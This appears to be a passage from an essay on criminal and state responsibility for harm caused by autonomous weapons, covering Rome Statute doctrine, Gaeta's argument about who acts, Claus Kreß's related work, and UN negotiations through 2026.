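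The verdict depends on what the commander wanted and knew. A commander who wanted the bus destroyed is guilty, and the weapon's autonomy makes no difference. The same is probably true of one who knew that the system attacked every large vehicle and that a bus was on the road. A commander who had read that the system sometimes confused buses with troop carriers, but sent it anyway in the hope that all would go well, was reckless, and Article 30 does not cover recklessness. If careful tests had revealed no such fault, the commander did nothing blameworthy and should be acquitted.

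The gap is therefore most troubling when the commander gambled. Yet an artillery officer who takes a similar gamble with ordinary shells has the same defence, so autonomous weapons did not create the problem. McFarland (2020) denies in *Accountability* that autonomy produces a gap at all, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks the problem is overstated. Bo (2025) replied to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the law need not always leave such gaps for mistakes in war, with or without AI. Autonomy could still widen the existing gap, because the less a commander can foresee about a weapon's behaviour, the less often a prosecutor will be able to prove knowledge.

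Jain considered whether the rules on using another person as a tool could help. Danaher illustrates them with a woman who gives her ten-year-old son poisoned sugar to put in his father's tea. The boy is innocent and the mother is the murderer. The Rome Statute has a comparable rule, which the ICC also applies to people who commit crimes through an organisation they control. If an autonomous weapon resembled the boy, its commander would be in the mother's position. But the mother wanted her husband dead, while the commander wanted to hit armoured vehicles, so the intent the prosecutor needs is still missing. Justice in Conflict reports that Paola Gaeta, another legal scholar, nevertheless wants to adapt this rule to treat the weapon as an "unwitting intermediary".

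Command responsibility, in Article 28, looks more promising because it has a lower mental element. The prosecutor must prove that a military commander had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In the bus case, the prosecutor could argue that the commander should have read the test reports and kept the system off a road that civilians used.

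For command responsibility to apply, the weapon would have to be a subordinate, and Spadaro argues that it cannot be one. The ICC assesses a commander's effective control by factors such as the power to promote and discipline, which make sense only for people. A commander must be able to punish subordinates or report them for prosecution, and reprogramming a machine is neither. The subordinate must also have committed a crime with the required mental element, and a machine has no intent.

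Spadaro was answering the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who argue that an autonomous weapon is enough like a soldier to be treated as a subordinate, because a commander can withdraw it, replace it or confine it to an area. They also argue that the weapon need only carry out the outward act, because a superior can be liable even when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as a mental disorder. Spadaro replies that armies withdraw and replace all kinds of weapons without treating them as subordinates, and that excuses are exceptions for people who could normally be guilty, which a machine never could be. Spadaro's argument is stronger, since Article 28 refers to forces and subordinates and was plainly written for human beings.

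Article 28 could still apply through a human operator. If the operator had deliberately set the system to attack buses, that would be a crime, and a commander who should have noticed could be liable for failing to stop it. But if the operator honestly believed that the system would attack only armoured vehicles, there would be no underlying crime, so the charge against the commander would fail.

### Remedies and their price

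One remedy is to lower the mental element. Jain distinguishes machines that act for reasons of their own from machines whose behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. The second kind can be hard to predict, and Danaher concludes from Jain's analysis that the law could hold their commanders liable only for recklessness or negligence. Under such a rule, a court could convict the commander who took a risk with the bus.

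Danaher also sets out the difficulties. Courts disagree about what recklessness requires, and a risk that alarms civilians may be routine for an officer. It is also unclear whether the commander must have foreseen the danger to a bus or only the danger to civilians in general. Negligence raises the question of what a reasonable commander would have foreseen about a machine that fails in an unprecedented way. Some risk is always foreseeable, and if that were enough for guilt, armies might stop using or developing the weapons. Opponents would welcome this, but others would regret losing the possible benefits.

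Another objection concerns fairness. Spadaro quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who considers it unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a weapon that they can neither predict nor punish. This argument is stronger against liability for negligence than for recklessness, because a reckless commander foresaw the danger and chose to accept it.

Corn would move liability from the battlefield to the officials who approve weapons. Under this "procurement responsibility", an official would answer for violations the weapon causes if the approval process had been objectively inadequate. In the bus case, prosecutors would ask whether anyone had tested the system on civilian vehicles before the army bought it. The idea is attractive because officials who buy weapons have more time and technical advice than a commander in battle.

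Holding procurement officials responsible doesn't fit the current doctrine of command responsibility, however. Corn concedes that they rarely command anyone. Spadaro's objections also apply, since the weapon isn't their subordinate, just as it isn't the field commander's. Danaher adds that the superior must have control at the time of the subordinate's crime, and an official may have approved the weapon years before it hit the bus. States would probably have to create a new offence, perhaps one of approving a weapon without adequate tests.

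Other writers have proposed strict liability, which requires no fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject it in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*. If strict liability were a rule of criminal law, courts would convict even a commander whose tests had found nothing wrong. Crootof's *War Torts* leaves criminal law aside and proposes making states liable for the harm.

Jain proposed overlapping criminal and civil responsibility, and did not expect one rule to cover everyone involved. Liu's chapter likewise separates two types of responsibility problem. In a 2012 article, Liu had placed autonomous weapons somewhere between weapons and combatants. If that is right, it helps explain why rules written for either fit autonomous weapons so poorly.

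### The conclusion and the reviews

Bhuta, Beck and Geiß subtitled their conclusion "concluding reflections and open questions". According to the publisher's description, the book's contributors address three questions: who bears responsibility for the weapons, whether they violate fundamental legal and ethical norms, and how to regulate their development. The contributors did not agree on an answer to any of them. Lieblich and Benvenisti would forbid machines from making the final decision to kill, while Corn would regulate the weapons' development and hold procurement officials liable.

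Danaher reviewed the book in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in August 2017. Danaher had already written about Jain's chapter that March, calling it a thorough overview with much insight. Danaher thought debates about killer robots often neglected the legal doctrines that Jain examined, although lawyers had long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. The Association for Politics and the Life Sciences published another review of the book in November 2018.

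## Links to military AI since 2016

Kreß appears to have written nothing of his own about autonomous weapons since the 2016 book, and no lecture, interview or statement by him on military AI has been found. His latest publication list seems to be from January 2024, and the book is the only title on it that concerns the subject. His institute's news up to January 2026, in the University of Cologne's *Archive*, is mostly about Ukraine, Gaza, the ICC and immunity. A remark inside a longer text might not be apparent from these titles and headlines, but an article on the subject probably would be.

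Kreß came closest to commenting on new weapons in September 2024, when he told the German radio station Deutschlandfunk that the explosions of pagers and radios that had just killed and injured people in Lebanon were very problematic under international law. The devices were not autonomous weapons, because they did not select targets and exploded when the attackers chose. The attackers could hardly have known who was beside each device, and a similar worry arises when a commander launches a weapon that will find its own targets. But objecting to the pager attack does not commit Kreß to a view on such weapons.

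The remaining links come from other people's work and from neighbouring fields of law. Eliav Lieblich, who argued in the 2016 book that machines must not make the final decision to kill, came to Cologne in August 2024 as the institute's first Hans Kelsen Visiting Professor. In its news, the institute mentions no event on autonomous weapons during his visit.

### Gaeta's essay on who acts

Paola Gaeta is a professor of international law in Geneva who led a research project on autonomous weapons and war crimes. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) thanked Kreß and two other lawyers, Guido Acquaviva and Thomas Weigend, for detailed comments on an advanced draft. Kreß has therefore studied at least one argument about autonomous weapons closely, though the acknowledgement does not show whether he agreed with it. He also sits on the editorial board of the journal that published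 the essay, and he contributed to a commentary on the Rome Statute that Gaeta co-edited in 2002.

On the responsibility gap, Gaeta first asks whether anyone has acted, whereas most writers ask what the commander intended or knew. A crime requires an act as well as a mental element, and a state breaks international law only through an act of its own. If a weapon malfunctions and attacks something nobody meant to hit, it is not obvious that anyone has acted.

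The essay concerns weapons that use machine learning to find and attack targets, so neither the programmer nor the user can fully predict their behavior. Gaeta includes certain loitering munitions, which are drones that search an area for something to destroy.

Gaeta rejects the view that the weapon itself acts. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy counts any movement of a machine as an act, even when a person steers it by remote control. On the traditional view, however, an act is a bodily movement that a person wills, and a machine only carries out an algorithm that people created. Under a theory prevalent in Germany and the Netherlands, the test is whether conduct has an impact in the social sphere, but Gaeta agrees with critics who think AI systems do not yet have enough social importance to count as actors.

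Courts have so far held the human user responsible. Gaeta cites the conviction of a driver whose Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. The example is of limited help for weapons because Tesla drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over, while a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon may have no way to supervise it.

Gaeta's better argument rests on the wording of the war crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a person commits the crime of attacking civilians by directing an attack against them, even if nobody dies. Gaeta argues that whoever uses the weapon directs the attack, even if an algorithm identifies, selects and strikes the target.

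The commander in the bus case might reply that attacking the convoy was their act but striking the bus was not. Gaeta treats directing an attack as the act, and the fact that civilians are its object as a circumstance. The commander's mistake about the bus therefore bears on guilt, but the attack is still the commander's act.

This distinction also affects the mental element. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent only for the act and to have accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. The ICC's rules require intent for both. A commander who took a known risk with the bus might have been convicted by the tribunal but would probably not be convicted by the ICC. Gaeta shows that a human being acts whenever such a weapon attacks, but this does not close the gap in the ICC's mental element.

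The argument does not cover programmers either. Gaeta notes that they usually work in peacetime, and a war crime needs a link to an armed conflict. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers help decide how the weapon will behave and so keep some control over it even when somebody else uses it. Gaeta suggests instead that the 1977 treaty obliging states to review new weapons might also impose duties on the individuals involved, who could then be criminally liable for a serious failure to review a weapon. This approach remains untested.

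### Attribution to the state

The second half of Gaeta's argument concerns attribution, the rules that decide when conduct counts as a state's. These rules refer to what people do. Gaeta opposes the view that, because a state can act only through human beings, a strike caused by a system failure is nobody's conduct and cannot be attributed to the state.

Gaeta considers attribution "unquestionable" once one correctly understands what an act of state is, even for strikes the user did not intend. Otherwise, Gaeta warns, it could become almost impossible to establish that a state had violated the law of armed conflict.

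The warning shows how bad the consequences of the opposing view would be, but a rule with bad consequences can still be the law. The argument about individuals is stronger. If the soldier who launches the weapon carries out the attack, so does the state, because soldiers are part of the state and their conduct on duty counts as its conduct even when they disobey orders. There is then no need to decide whether a machine can act for a state.

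Attribution alone does not make the state liable. The law of armed conflict does not forbid every mistake, so a claimant would still have to show a breach, for instance that the army failed to take feasible precautions before sending the system down a road that civilians used. The state might also plead *force majeure*, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond its control that make compliance impossible. But under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use that excuse if it assumed the risk, as it arguably does when its army knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon.

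Kreß had written about attribution long before Gaeta's essay. In 2001 he published an article in French, about fifty pages long, on the *de facto* organ, a private person whose acts count as the state's even though they hold no office. In 2010 he and the international lawyer Luigi Condorelli contributed the chapter on general considerations to a handbook on international responsibility. This work makes him an obvious choice to comment on Gaeta's draft.

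The question in the 2001 article, however, differs from Gaeta's and usually arises when a government supports an armed group abroad. The ICJ held in 1986 that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the Contra rebels it supported in Nicaragua, because it lacked "effective control" over the operations in question. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised groups. Control matters in these cases because the fighters are not part of the state and can act on their own.

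Applying either test to an autonomous weapon would be a mistake, because a state would be responsible for less as its weapons became harder to control, and it could escape responsibility by buying the least predictable model. The soldier who uses the weapon already provides the link to the state, so no test of control over the machine is necessary. It is unknown whether Kreß would put it this way, since neither of his two works is about weapons.

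### The Viveros doctorate

Kreß also supervises a doctorate on the subject by Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. According to *Jimena Viveros*, a biography from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the thesis examines how AI and autonomous weapons affect the law and policy of international peace and security, and proposes ways to limit the risks.

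The thesis was apparently still unfinished in 2025. ICRAC's biography of Viveros, which lists a publication from March 2025, describes her as finalising it, as does the ICRC's *Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez*. The Cologne institute had not announced its completion by January 2026. Viveros also translated Kreß's study of the Ukraine war and the prohibition of the use of force into Spanish in 2023.

A supervisor judges how well a candidate has defended a thesis and need not agree with its conclusions. Viveros Álvarez's published views are also too bold to attribute to Kreß without evidence. In an April 2024 essay in the *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Viveros Álvarez argued that large drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that states should ban them.

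A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions. The United States tested a swarm of 103 drones in 2016. In 2021, Israel became the first country to use one openly in war, when a swarm located Hamas militants and passed their positions to missile crews on the ground.

Viveros starts from a 1977 UN General Assembly resolution, which counts future weapons as weapons of mass destruction if their destructive effect is comparable to that of an atomic bomb or of chemical or biological weapons. Swarms could grow to thousands of drones, and Viveros argues that at some size they would reach that threshold whatever explosives they carried. No operator could keep track of so many machines, so their attacks would be unpredictable and therefore indiscriminate. Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would discourage states from using them and bring them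 under existing treaties that forbid such weapons in orbit and on the seabed.

The number of drones alone does not support all of these claims. A navy could send a thousand drones against warships on the open sea, where their number would not endanger civilians. Viveros also argues that using any weapon of mass destruction would satisfy the contextual elements of crimes against humanity. But those crimes require an attack directed against a civilian population, which the attack on the warships would not be.

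The argument about errors is more persuasive. Viveros writes that one faulty drone could mistake a school bus for a target and pass the mistake on to others, which might then attack several school buses. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre for a related danger that exists even when the weapons do not communicate, because identical systems are likely to share any software flaw. This is a problem for Corn's proposal in the 2016 book to measure autonomous weapons against well-trained soldiers, because thousands of soldiers rarely make the same mistake at the same moment.

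Viveros also believes that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Gaeta is more confident that there is always a human act and a responsible state. Kreß has helped both with their work, which is another reason not to infer his opinion from either of theirs.

### Prohibited weapons and cyber operations

Kreß has written directly about weapons law in one place, a German commentary on criminal law. His 23 pages there deal with section 12 of the Code of Crimes under International Law, which he had helped to draft. The section makes it a war crime to use certain weapons. As enacted in 2002, it covered poison and poisoned weapons, biological and chemical weapons, and bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. A reform in 2024 added blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

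Section 12 does not cover autonomous weapons as such, because it lists weapons by what they do to the human body, not by how they find their targets. It would cover a drone that fired expanding bullets, with or without a pilot, because of the bullets. If an autonomous weapon with ordinary ammunition attacked civilians, prosecutors would have to rely on section 11, on prohibited methods of warfare, and prove the mental element.

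The Rome Statute has a broader clause on inherently indiscriminate weapons, but Viveros points out that it applies only to weapons listed in an annex that states have never agreed on. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), written by researchers for the German parliament, states that lethal autonomous weapons do not in principle violate international law. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026), Marxsen reports that the German armed forces want weapons with autonomous capabilities and urges the government to press for international rules.

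The Tallinn Manuals are less closely related to military AI, since in them experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, not to weapons that select people or vehicles. According to Kreß's curriculum vitae, he belonged to the expert group for the second manual from 2015 to 2017 and joined the group for the third in 2024. The second manual's most relevant rule for autonomy prohibits indiscriminate means of cyber warfare, which would cover malicious code that spreads to civilian networks beyond the attacker's control. Such code resembles an autonomous weapon in that nobody directs it after release. The manual records the group's positions without naming who held them, so readers cannot tell from it which ones Kreß held.

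### Weapons and negotiations in 2025 and 2026

Fully autonomous attacks still seem to be uncommon in war. Activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, but there has been no widespread rollout, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). AI does already influence killing by proposing which people to target, Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Maschine am Abzug*. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiating a set of rules. At the conference, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The members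 instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding.
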